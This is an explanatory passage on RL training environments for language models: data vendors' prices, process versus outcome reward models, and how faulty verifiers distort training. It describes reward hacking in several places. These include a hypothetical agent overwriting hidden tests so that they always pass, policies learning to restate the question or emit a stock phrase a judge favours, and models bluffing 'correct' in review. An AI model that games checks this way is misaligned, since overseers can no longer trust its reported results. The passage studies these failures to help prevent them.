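Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a task usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and that $20,000 was possible but rare. Contracts often came to six or seven figures per quarter. Two founders separately said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. A set of 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $1 million if shared, or $4 million to $5 million if exclusive.

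A lab can spend more on training with a task than on buying it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize that a lab uses about $2,400 of computing power per task during training. If a $200 task turns out to be faulty, the lab has wasted about $2,600.

Prices for the best tasks seem to have risen since then. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (许, July 2026) reported analysts' estimates that high-quality software engineering tasks cost more than $10,000 each and that the major labs' data budgets would exceed $10 billion for the year. Vendors' sales rose too. Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, with about 91% coming from AI model developers, according to a financial document described in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026). Snorkel AI began by selling software tools and now sells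 finished datasets and environments. Its annualized revenue grew from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year, according to *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026).

Small specialists have also found customers. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, profiled Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said that four of the five leading American labs with closed models were paying customers and that annualized revenue had passed mid-eight figures. Wu also estimated that the company has to double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months to keep them useful for training. A hand-built task loses its value once models always pass it, whereas Zeng and colleagues' generator can produce a longer list.

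It is hard to say how much of this money pays for environments. Mercor's and Snorkel's revenue includes other kinds of training data. Scale AI, another data company, said in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved environments, but their share of revenue could be different. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays an estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, with no separate figure for environments. Vendors' sales also leave out the many environments that labs build themselves.

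Computing power still costs far more than environments. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly ten times that on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### What a buyer has to assume

A lab that trains on a clone of a website assumes that the clone behaves like the real site. A basic clone costs about $20,000, and one lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many are buggy, hastily written with AI and useless for training. Suppose the price filter on a booking-site clone does nothing. An agent will then pass only if it ignores the filter and reads every listing, so training teaches it a slow habit that makes no sense on the real site. This can happen even with a perfect grader,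 because the fault is in the transitions, meaning how the site responds to the agent's actions.

The lab also assumes that the tasks resemble real work, but small differences in wording can change what a task measures. In Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment built by the data company Turing, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions gave the exact calendar identifiers, but only about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language, as a colleague would. Vendors also have a financial incentive to build easier tasks. The Tencent team notes that short tasks in a single application accumulate because they are cheap to build, while long jobs across several applications remain scarce.

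Vendors are trying to make their environments more like real jobs. Working professionals wrote and reviewed Halluminate's set of 88 tasks, which are based on anonymized private-equity deals. In one task, the agent had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms kept changing. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% across the set. 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据* (2026) reported that Mercor has looked for startups that have closed or been sold, so that it can buy their code, emails, chat messages and meeting records. Such records show what people did at work, but a vendor still has to decide what counts as doing it well.

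That decision leads to the last assumption, that a higher score means more valuable work. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests for a coding task, but some involve better engineering decisions than others. OpenEnv's maintainers describe a project in which a model had to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Checks on the drawing's structure rewarded bicycle-like shapes, even though the model had not learned to draw the bird. The startup Plato builds simulated workplaces and grades both the result and how the agent reached it, including whether it followed the rules. The company says this stops agents from gaming the test (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*), but checks on the process are also proxies that an agent might learn to satisfy.

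Buyers can test a package without trusting its grader by training one model with the package and one without it, then comparing the two on other work. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on Chinese data companies, reports that labs in China have begun to run such comparisons and that they blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be a mess. These buyers use improvement on other work as their ground truth, instead of the stored tests or reference solution that the grader uses.

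The same package can meet one standard and fail the other. Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments of puzzles, such as sorting numbers without running any code. No employer needs a model to do that, since a sorting program is faster and more reliable. Training on all 400 raised a small model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing power. So tasks can be worth buying without resembling anyone's job, at least for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and for benchmarks in mathematics, code and logic. The results don't show whether puzzles would also help an agent revise a contract from 160 files.

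## Are scores for single reasoning steps rewards or values?

The grader in an environment package usually gives one score, after the attempt has ended, so GRPO gives equal credit to helpful and harmful commands in the same attempt. Researchers have therefore trained networks that score an attempt partway through. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from whether whole solutions reached the right answer, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from a label on each step. Despite their names, many of these networks estimate values in the textbook's sense, meaning the total reward still to come. The difference between rewards and values matters most when training adds up the scores.

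### A network that predicts the final answer

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built the first outcome reward model (ORM) in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the OpenAI paper that released GSM8K. They called it a "verifier", and the name ORM came a year later. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second network to predict those labels. Given a new problem, the first network wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one that the second scored highest. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

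By default, the second network makes a prediction after every token, and every token in a solution has the same label, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose many training solutions start with the same line and 30% of them end in the right answer. That line is then labeled 1 in 30% of cases, so the prediction that minimizes the loss is 0.3. This is the chance that the model that wrote the solutions will reach the right answer from that point. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, the prediction is also that model's value function. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that their network "can be viewed as a token-level value function". The network eventually chose solutions better than a version that judged only complete ones.

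In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert distinguishes ORMs from value functions by how developers train them. An ORM learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions, while PPO's value network keeps learning from the current policy's attempts. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time from a given point in a solution, and training raises that to 60%, an ORM trained beforehand will still predict 0.3.

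Lambert also gives an example in which each correct token earns a reward of 1. The ORM predicts the reward for the current token, while the value function predicts the total reward from that token on. The example doesn't fit Cobbe and colleagues' labels, which record only whether a solution's final answer was correct. Their ORM is closer to a value function for the policy that generated its training data.

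### People who mark each step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) named the two kinds of model in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. To train a PRM, the DeepMind team showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. The team treated every step before it as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

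The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that contains an incorrect statement or must be undone to reach the correct solution. The second criterion concerns the future, but only whether success is still possible, not how likely a particular model is to succeed.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to problems from the harder MATH dataset. They mostly showed labelers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, since each contained a mistake the PRM had missed. Labelers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative. These labels, too, measure slightly more than correctness. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a positive step must also make progress towards the solution. An accurate restatement of the question would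 therefore be neutral.

The resulting PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, but if one of them is at 0.10 instead, the score falls to 0.08. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 candidate solutions per question, the PRM picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, the ORM 63.8%, and a majority vote 61.3%. Because the PRM and the ORM had been trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller models on identical sets, using the large PRM to supply the labels. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size.

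Whether a deduction counts as valid can depend on the labelling convention, though not on who continues the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps by translating them into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in solutions, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Over three checkpoints of one training run, the number of solutions in which the model flagged an earlier step than the one marked in ProcessBench rose from 158 to 379. The paper attributes most of the model's shortfall on ProcessBench to the difference in conventions, but it includes no direct test of this. It also describes a mathematically sound step that was labelled "incorrect" because the Lean translation named a library theorem in a form that the software did not accept.

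### Labels that depend on who finishes the task

Because human step labels are expensive, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, got theirs by sampling. A model starts from a given step and writes several continuations, and a program checks which of them reach the stored answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes the two common kinds of label as functions of the policy $\pi$ that writes the continuations:

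$$\hat{y}^{\text{soft}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big(a^{(k)} = a^*\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\text{hard}}(\pi) = \max_{k}\ \mathbb{1}\big(a^{(k)} = a^*\big)$$

Here $a^{(k)}$ is the answer that the $k$-th continuation reaches, $a^*$ is the stored answer, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does.

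The same method works for the date bug, with the tests in place of a stored answer. Suppose the agent has just opened the right file. If the current model continues eight times from there and passes three times, the soft label for the command that opened the file is 3/8, or 0.375. If a stronger model continues eight times from the same point and passes seven times, the label is 0.875. The command, the repository and the tests are the same, so the command is no more correct. The label changes because it estimates the action value $q_\pi(s,a)$, which depends on the model $\pi$ that continues. The estimate is rough with only eight continuations. If the true rate is 0.40, the standard error is about 0.17.

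A hard label also depends on the policy and the number of continuations, although it looks more like a judgement of correctness and would be 1 for both models in this example. If a model recovers from a mistake one time in ten, the mistake gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, with four continuations. The probability is 57% with eight continuations and over 99% with 64. Wang and colleagues found that hard labels matched their own judgements of 160 steps 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. They attributed the decline to false positives.

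They explicitly defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Later papers call the same estimate a value, as the textbook does. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trains a "value model" on sampled continuations, and *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) interprets the success rate from a step as the value of that state. *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (2024) defines a step-level reward model as a value or action-value function. These papers use different names but largely agree on the mathematics.

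Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, a different task from predicting future success. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group, trained PRMs on three kinds of labels and tested how well they picked the best of eight solutions and how well they found the first error in solutions from ProcessBench. The error-finding score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them.

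| Source of step labels | Final answer correct, best of eight | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (Lightman and colleagues) | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The ranking of the labels reverses between the two tests, with labels that estimate success doing best at picking final answers and labels that record correctness doing best at finding errors. The first result is weak, because the three scores differ by only one percentage point and a simple majority vote, at 66.2%, beat them all. Wang and colleagues' original labels gave 64.3%, lower than the human labels. The gap in error-finding is much larger. On the hardest group of problems, the human labels scored 44.3 and the sampled labels 19.8. The human labels came from different solutions, which could explain part of the gap. But the judge's labels covered the same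 860,000 solutions as the sampled labels and were still better for finding errors.

### What happens when training adds up the scores

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes total reward, so using a value as the reward for each step can favour long attempts. Three steps with a value of 0.8 each total 2.4, while ten steps with a value of 0.5 each total 5.0. The longer attempt earns more, even though the shorter one was more likely to succeed at every point. A more accurate network would not fix this, because each value already includes the reward expected at the end, and adding up ten values counts that reward ten times.

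Correctness scores have a similar problem. Ten true but useless remarks would earn 10 if each correct step earned 1.

Rewarding the *change* in value removes the incentive. If $V_0$ is the value at the start and $V_t$ the value after step $t$, the changes over $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_t - V_{t-1}\big) = V_T - V_0$$

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Suppose an attempt at the date bug starts at 0.25, rises to 0.40 when the agent opens the right file, falls to 0.10 after a bad edit, and ends at 0 when the tests fail. The rewards are +0.15, −0.30 and −0.10, which add up to −0.25, the number that GRPO gave every command in a failing attempt before scaling. Here opening the file gets some credit and the edit gets most of the blame. If the agent instead repeated the bug report to itself ten times and its chances stayed the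 same, it would earn nothing for doing so.

Designers can also add such changes to an existing reward, a technique called reward shaping. They choose some function of the state, called a potential, and reward each step by how much the potential rises. If the potential is zero whenever an attempt ends, the additions always total $-V_0$. Every attempt from the same starting point then gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. This holds even if the potential is a poor estimate of the value, because errors at intermediate steps cancel. A bad potential can slow learning, but an agent can't collect extra reward from the additions by repeatedly returning to the same states.

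Because of this cancellation, the additions from shaping sum to the same amount for every attempt in the group. A method that gives every token the attempt's total reward, as GRPO does with the test result, would therefore get no benefit from them. Training can use them only if it credits each step separately.

### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that process rewards should be advantages, which measure how much a step changes the chance of success. Their first example uses beam search, which extends several partial solutions, scores the results and keeps only a few. One possible step lowers its solution's chance of success by 0.05, while a possible step in another partial solution raises that solution's chance by 0.20.

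Suppose the latest step lowered the first solution's value from 0.60 to 0.55 and raised the second's from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by value still puts the first solution ahead, while ranking by advantage puts the second ahead.

Preferring the solution at 0.55 isn't a mistake in itself, since it still has the better chance. Setlur and colleagues' argument is that a search with limited room should also explore solutions that are improving. They accept that the problem won't arise on every question, and that it would disappear if the search could keep every partial solution. Their score therefore combines both quantities:

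$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $Q^\pi$ is its action value, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the advantage. The advantage comes from a different policy $\mu$, called the prover. It is the change in the prover's success rate if the prover takes over after the step instead of before it.

If the policy were its own prover, the score would become $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi - \alpha V^\pi$. The last term is the same for every step the policy could take from a given state, so the average update would differ only in size from the update with the outcome reward alone.

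The prover also can't be too weak or too strong. A very weak prover fails both before and after almost every step, and a very strong one succeeds both times, so both give advantages close to zero. Setlur and colleagues often used a prover that makes $K$ attempts and keeps the best one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the system can recognize a correct solution, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose a step raises $p$ from 0.10 to 0.20. With $K = 4$, the prover's success rate rises from 0.34 to 0.59, an advantage of 0.25. With $K = 32$, it rises from 0.966 to 0.999, an advantage of 0.03. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments, $K = 4$ worked better than $K = 2$ or $K = 32$.

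They tested the method on MATH problems with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with the combined score was over 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions. For the 9-billion-parameter model, it was also about eight times as compute-efficient as beam search with values alone. This second comparison directly tests the effect of adding the advantage. In reinforcement learning, the combined score raised accuracy by more than 6% over the outcome reward alone and needed about a fifth or a sixth as many samples. PRMs trained on sampled labels had previously gained only 1 to 2% over ORMs. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for training both itself and the 9-billion-parameter model, so a prover can help a stronger policy.

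The reinforcement learning experiment compared the combined score with the outcome reward, so it doesn't isolate the choice between advantages and values. A more relevant observation is that when Setlur and colleagues used the action values of strong provers as rewards, the policies learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A prover that solves a problem 95% of the time will probably still do so after the policy restates it, so the restatement has a value of about 0.95 and an advantage of about zero.

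Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own change in the prover's value, so their method is not pure reward shaping. If training also credited the step with all the later changes, the total would be the final result minus the prover's value before the step, and the prover would again have no effect on the average update. Crediting only the step's own change lets the prover influence what the policy learns, but it gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The method therefore also requires that the prover's ranking of steps not conflict too much with the policy's own.

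### Steps that are neither right nor wrong

The case for using values is stronger for agents than for mathematics. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM* that an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can often go back. An agent posting a comment may first have to leave the page to log in. Neither click is correct or incorrect in the way that a line of algebra is, so the paper scores an action by how promising the agent's position is afterwards and how much progress the action makes.

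Their network predicts action values, and its training loss has two parts. The first penalizes errors in the predicted values. The second penalizes errors in the difference between one step's prediction and the next:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t - \hat{Q}_t\big)^2\Big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $M_t$ is the network's prediction after step $t$, $\hat{Q}_t$ is the label, and $\beta$ is a weight. Suppose the labels for two consecutive steps are 0.25 and 0.40. Predictions of 0.35 and 0.50 are both too high by 0.10, but the difference between them is right, so the second part of the loss is zero. Predictions of 0.35 and 0.30 are also wrong by 0.10 each, but they make a helpful step look harmful, and the second part penalizes this. If the network predicted every label exactly, both parts would be zero.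 AgentPRM is therefore still a value model, trained with an extra penalty for errors in the change in value between steps.

Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM on a simulated shop, a grid world and a crafting game. With a 3-billion-parameter agent and their widest beam search, AgentPRM succeeded on 76.0% of the shopping tasks, compared with 54.5% for a value model that gave every step its attempt's final reward, and 57.0% for an ORM. In the grid world it was only slightly ahead of the value model, at 89.8 against 89.1. Each setting had only 90 to 100 test tasks, and the models differed in their labeling methods as well as their losses. But removing the second part of AgentPRM's loss also lowered its results, which is better evidence that progress matters. When the models served as rewards in PPO training on two of the tasks, AgentPRM gave steadier improvement than the others.

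Work from 2026 is divided on whether to judge an agent's steps directly. *PRO-Step* (2026) does so for systems that answer questions by searching documents, using a language model to label the steps. A stronger model then checked a sample of the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models' agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps were 10% of the sample, so the last figure is uncertain. Still, low agreement on them isn't surprising, because the labeler had to decide whether a passage of reasoning added useful new information.

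*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a PRM is a learned judge, so it brings back the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that RLVR had removed from the final score. The paper replaces the PRM with a program that checks each step against a declared contract, such as a requirement that the step return a list of file names. The check is repeatable, but a list of the wrong files would pass if the contract covers only the format.

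### When the name makes little difference

Researchers often use step scores without adding them up. Cobbe and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all used their models to choose among finished solutions, without training a policy on the scores in these experiments. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, while Wang and colleagues used the lowest step score when ranking solutions. Under either rule, adding a step can't raise a solution's score. A developer who only needs a good ranking can reasonably call the model a reward model, a value model or a verifier, and judge it by how often its top-ranked solution is correct.

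Value and correctness also tend to agree in mathematics, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suggest that recognizing a correct step was easier for the network than working out the final answer. They also warn that the finding may not carry over to other fields, where bad behaviour can help an agent get a good outcome.

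The two kinds of model gave similar results in the reinforcement learning experiments. In the PRM version, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each step and the PRM chose one, until the solution was complete. The policy then learned to imitate the result. In the ORM version, the model chose among 96 complete solutions. The final answers were wrong on 12.9% of problems with the PRM and 12.7% with the ORM. Among correct answers, the reasoning contained a mistake in 3.8% with the PRM and 3.4% with the ORM. Each step in the PRM version was a separate episode, so the scores were used only to rank candidates. They were not added up across steps, so a longer solution could not earn a higher total.

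Wang and colleagues used step scores directly as rewards in PPO, rather than using the change in score from one step to the next. This raised their 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when an ORM scored only the end of each solution. On MATH, the model reached 33.0% with step scores and 31.3% with the ORM. So value-like scores can improve training even when used as ordinary rewards. A KL penalty and a 512-token limit may have kept the policy from lengthening solutions to collect more reward, but the experiment didn't test this.

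The textbook definition also gives some support to the looser usage. A reward is whatever number the agent is supposed to maximize, so a value estimate becomes a reward once a developer uses it as that number. What the network predicts is separate from how its output is used in training. Knox and colleagues made a similar point about networks that learn an advantage from people's preferences and then serve as rewards. Calling such a network a "reward model" correctly describes its use, but a developer who assumes that its scores can be added together may reward the agent for restating the question.

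Scoring steps by correctness or by value also affects which actions score highly when the final check is faulty. Suppose an agent working on the date bug finds a way to overwrite the hidden tests with ones that always pass. Every continuation from that point succeeds, so the sampled label for the command is 1, and its advantage is +0.75 if the value was 0.25 before. A reviewer who judged the command by itself would reject it. Uesato and colleagues give this kind of tampering as a reason to prefer feedback on the process, because if people evaluate each action separately, an agent can't make an action score higher by corrupting later evaluations. But the reviewer has to understand what the command does, which isn't necessary for computing the sampled label.

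## Does a passing grade show that the task was done?

Suppose a coding agent gets a hard task right in 2% of its attempts. The grader passes every right attempt, but it also passes 5% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 20 are right and 980 are wrong. The grader passes the 20 right attempts and 49 wrong ones, so 71% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If the agent got half of its attempts right, the same grader would pass 500 right attempts and 25 wrong ones, and only about 5% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong.

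In general, let $s$ be the share of attempts that are right, $\rho^+$ the false positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false negative rate. Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\rho^+(1-s)}{\rho^+(1-s) + (1-\rho^-)\,s}$$

False negatives also raise the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong, because they remove right attempts from the ones that pass. If the grader also failed a quarter of the right attempts, 77% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong. An attempt is "right" here if it did what the designer wanted. Experiments need a measurable substitute for this, such as a larger test suite, an exact formula or a programmer's reference patch.

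A share of 71% doesn't necessarily ruin training, since right attempts still earn more on average than wrong ones. In GRPO groups of eight, about two thirds of the groups with any passing attempt would contain no right attempt, so their updates would push the model towards wrong attempts. If the wrong attempts that pass have nothing in common, these updates point in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. The updates become dangerous when those attempts share something the model can learn to repeat.

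### Random errors and learnable ones

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in RLVR and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. It calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

With random errors, the average reward $\tilde r$ is a straight-line function of the reward $r^*$ that the designer intended:

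$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves the intended signal multiplied by $J$ (0.95 in the opening example). Rad and colleagues, whose theoretical analysis the review covers, predict slower learning when $J$ is positive, none when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative. Their experiments on code matched these predictions, but the type of error also mattered. At $J$ = 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with clean rewards.

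Some models learn well despite a lot of random error in their rewards. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of a model's training questions, and its score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, even though $J$ is 0.4 in that case and the theory predicts only a delay.

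Systematic errors can do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic and added errors to an accurate checker. Without those errors, the model answered 85.6% of problems correctly. When the checker also passed wrong answers that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead passed wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger word that worked only half the time had no such effect, because it earns less reward than genuine attempts once those pass more than half the time. The damage depended on how much more reward the trigger earned than the model's other answers, and on how often the model already produced it before training.

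Learned judges have unintended triggers. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model judge tended to approve answers that began with a stock phrase for introducing reasoning, and eventually 94% of the policy's outputs were just that phrase.

Rule-based answer checkers more often reject correct answers than accept wrong ones. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, most often written in an unexpected language, format or notation. Fixing such errors raised one model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5. A policy can learn to avoid systematic rejections of correct answers, just as it can learn to trigger false positives. For example, when a checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

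### A weak test suite that mostly inflated the score

Errors in the tests of real training sets are systematic, because a wrong program that passes the tests once will pass them every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how these errors affect training, using short Python exercises from a collection named MBPP. MBPP has about three tests per exercise, and a later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests for each exercise.

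Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 exercises, using GRPO for 400 steps with five random seeds for each version. One version earned its reward from the original tests and the other from the extra tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing it in writing before collecting the data, and set 1.5 percentage points as the smallest difference that would count as harm.

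The version with the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On held-out exercises, which Zhang scored with the extra tests, it scored 0.20 points lower, and the upper confidence limit for the gap was 0.75 points. So the weak tests inflated the training score without a detectable loss of ability. Two other small models also stayed within the 1.5-point margin.

The model did not get better at exploiting the tests either. About 15% of rewarded attempts failed the extra tests both near the start of training and near the end. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang also ran the two other models for 800 steps and found no growth, but only one gave enough data for that result to mean much.

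The extra tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and found that only 48% were definitely wrong. In other cases, the test was faulty or its input broke the rules of the exercise.

A check that took little compute identified, before training, the exercises where false positives would be most common. Zhang took 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and looked for ones that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. In training, 46% of the rewarded attempts on the flagged exercises were false positives, compared with 2% on the rest.

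### Training while an exact verifier keeps score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower task whose true score can be computed exactly. An access-control program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. The language model has to explain a decision by citing the features that settle it. There are 124,416 possible requests, so software can work out exactly which features those are.

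The exact reward combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that matter, with recall $R$, the share of the deciding features that the explanation cites:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several flawed verifiers. The exact verifier also scored every attempt, but its scores were not used in training.

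One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three were enough. If only those three are relevant, recall is 1 and precision is 3/8, so the exact score is about 0.55, but the flawed verifier gives it full marks. On held-out cases, the flawed verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

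Another verifier checked only the decision, which the model almost always got right, so every attempt in a group got the same reward. The model learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps, and its true score ended at 0.714. A verifier that misread each feature at random 5% of the time did little harm, with a true score of 0.821, but the score was 0.641 when the error rate was 30%. A verifier that used an outdated copy of the access rules did no measurable harm, with true scores of 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs. The scores it gave were often too low, but it usually ranked pairs of explanations correctly, which matters more in GRPO.

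Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The rate was 50% for the verifier that checked only the decision, 21% for the one that ignored irrelevant features, and 4% or less for the outdated rules. This rate, together with whether the verifier scored too high or too low, indicated which kind of failure to expect.

In ten further runs with other software and settings, the verifier that ignored irrelevant features lowered the true score every time, and seven of those drops were statistically clear. The drops were smaller than in the original runs, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference.

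### Why errors take over in some runs

Zhang's weak tests and the "python" trigger both rewarded wrong answers every time, but only the trigger destroyed the model's ability. This is probably because the trigger works on every problem, so every group that contains it reinforces the same habit. Citing every feature is a similarly general habit, whereas a wrong program for one Python exercise passes only that exercise's tests.

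When a correct program and a wrong one both pass in the same group, they earn the same reward, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one. Zhang found that in 12% of the groups with any passing attempt, every pass was a false positive, so training rewarded only wrong code in those groups. But the wrong programs varied, and in the most persistent case all 55 were different. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still find a general trick that these small models missed.

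The outcome can also depend on how much an unchecked answer pays. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, start from the fact that tests can show that a program is wrong but can't show that it is right. In their experiment, a model reviews Python functions. It earns $b$ for answering "correct", with no check. It earns $r$ for answering "buggy" if it also supplies an input on which the function really fails. On a buggy function, "correct" always pays $b$, while looking for a failing input pays $r$ with some probability $p$. To a first approximation, honest reviewing should therefore survive if

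$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One of their models found a valid input 73.5% of the time before training, so $r$ has to be more than 1.36 times $b$. They tested this rule in seven settings that also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no run above the threshold collapsed. A higher ratio is not always better, however. When $r$ was 3 times $b$, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

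They also compared a real check with a lottery that rewarded the honest answer at random. Both gave the same average reward at the start. On a logic task at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the real check dipped and then recovered, and gave the honest answer on 68% to 85% of the cases where bluffing was possible. All four runs with the lottery collapsed. The average reward at the start could not predict the result because the check rewarded the model for improving and the lottery did not.

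Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general condition for reward and correctness to move in opposite directions. Let $p$ now be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a right answer is $p(1-q)$ if the verifier has no false negatives, as they assume. If $p$ rises from 0.40 to 0.50 while $q$ rises from 10% to 40%, the average reward goes up by a quarter, but the probability of a right answer falls from 0.36 to 0.30. With dots for rates of change, reward rises while correctness falls at any moment when $\dot p > 0$ and

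$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

They also derive when $q$ itself will grow. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. The share of wrong answers among accepted ones grows when

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

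The first term is positive if learning to prefer right answers over rejected ones also makes accepted wrong answers more likely relative to right ones. If it is negative, it can limit these errors. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so errors that are already common tend to become more common.

The training log cannot show which case applies. The 40 tests give the same results whether the maintainers want the date fix to handle strings of spaces or don't care, so training would produce the same log either way. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can distinguish such cases using only the verifier's feedback, however much it collects. Someone has to add information about correctness, for instance by checking some of the patches against the bug report. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell. Adding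 correctness labels for some of the answers then reversed the trend.

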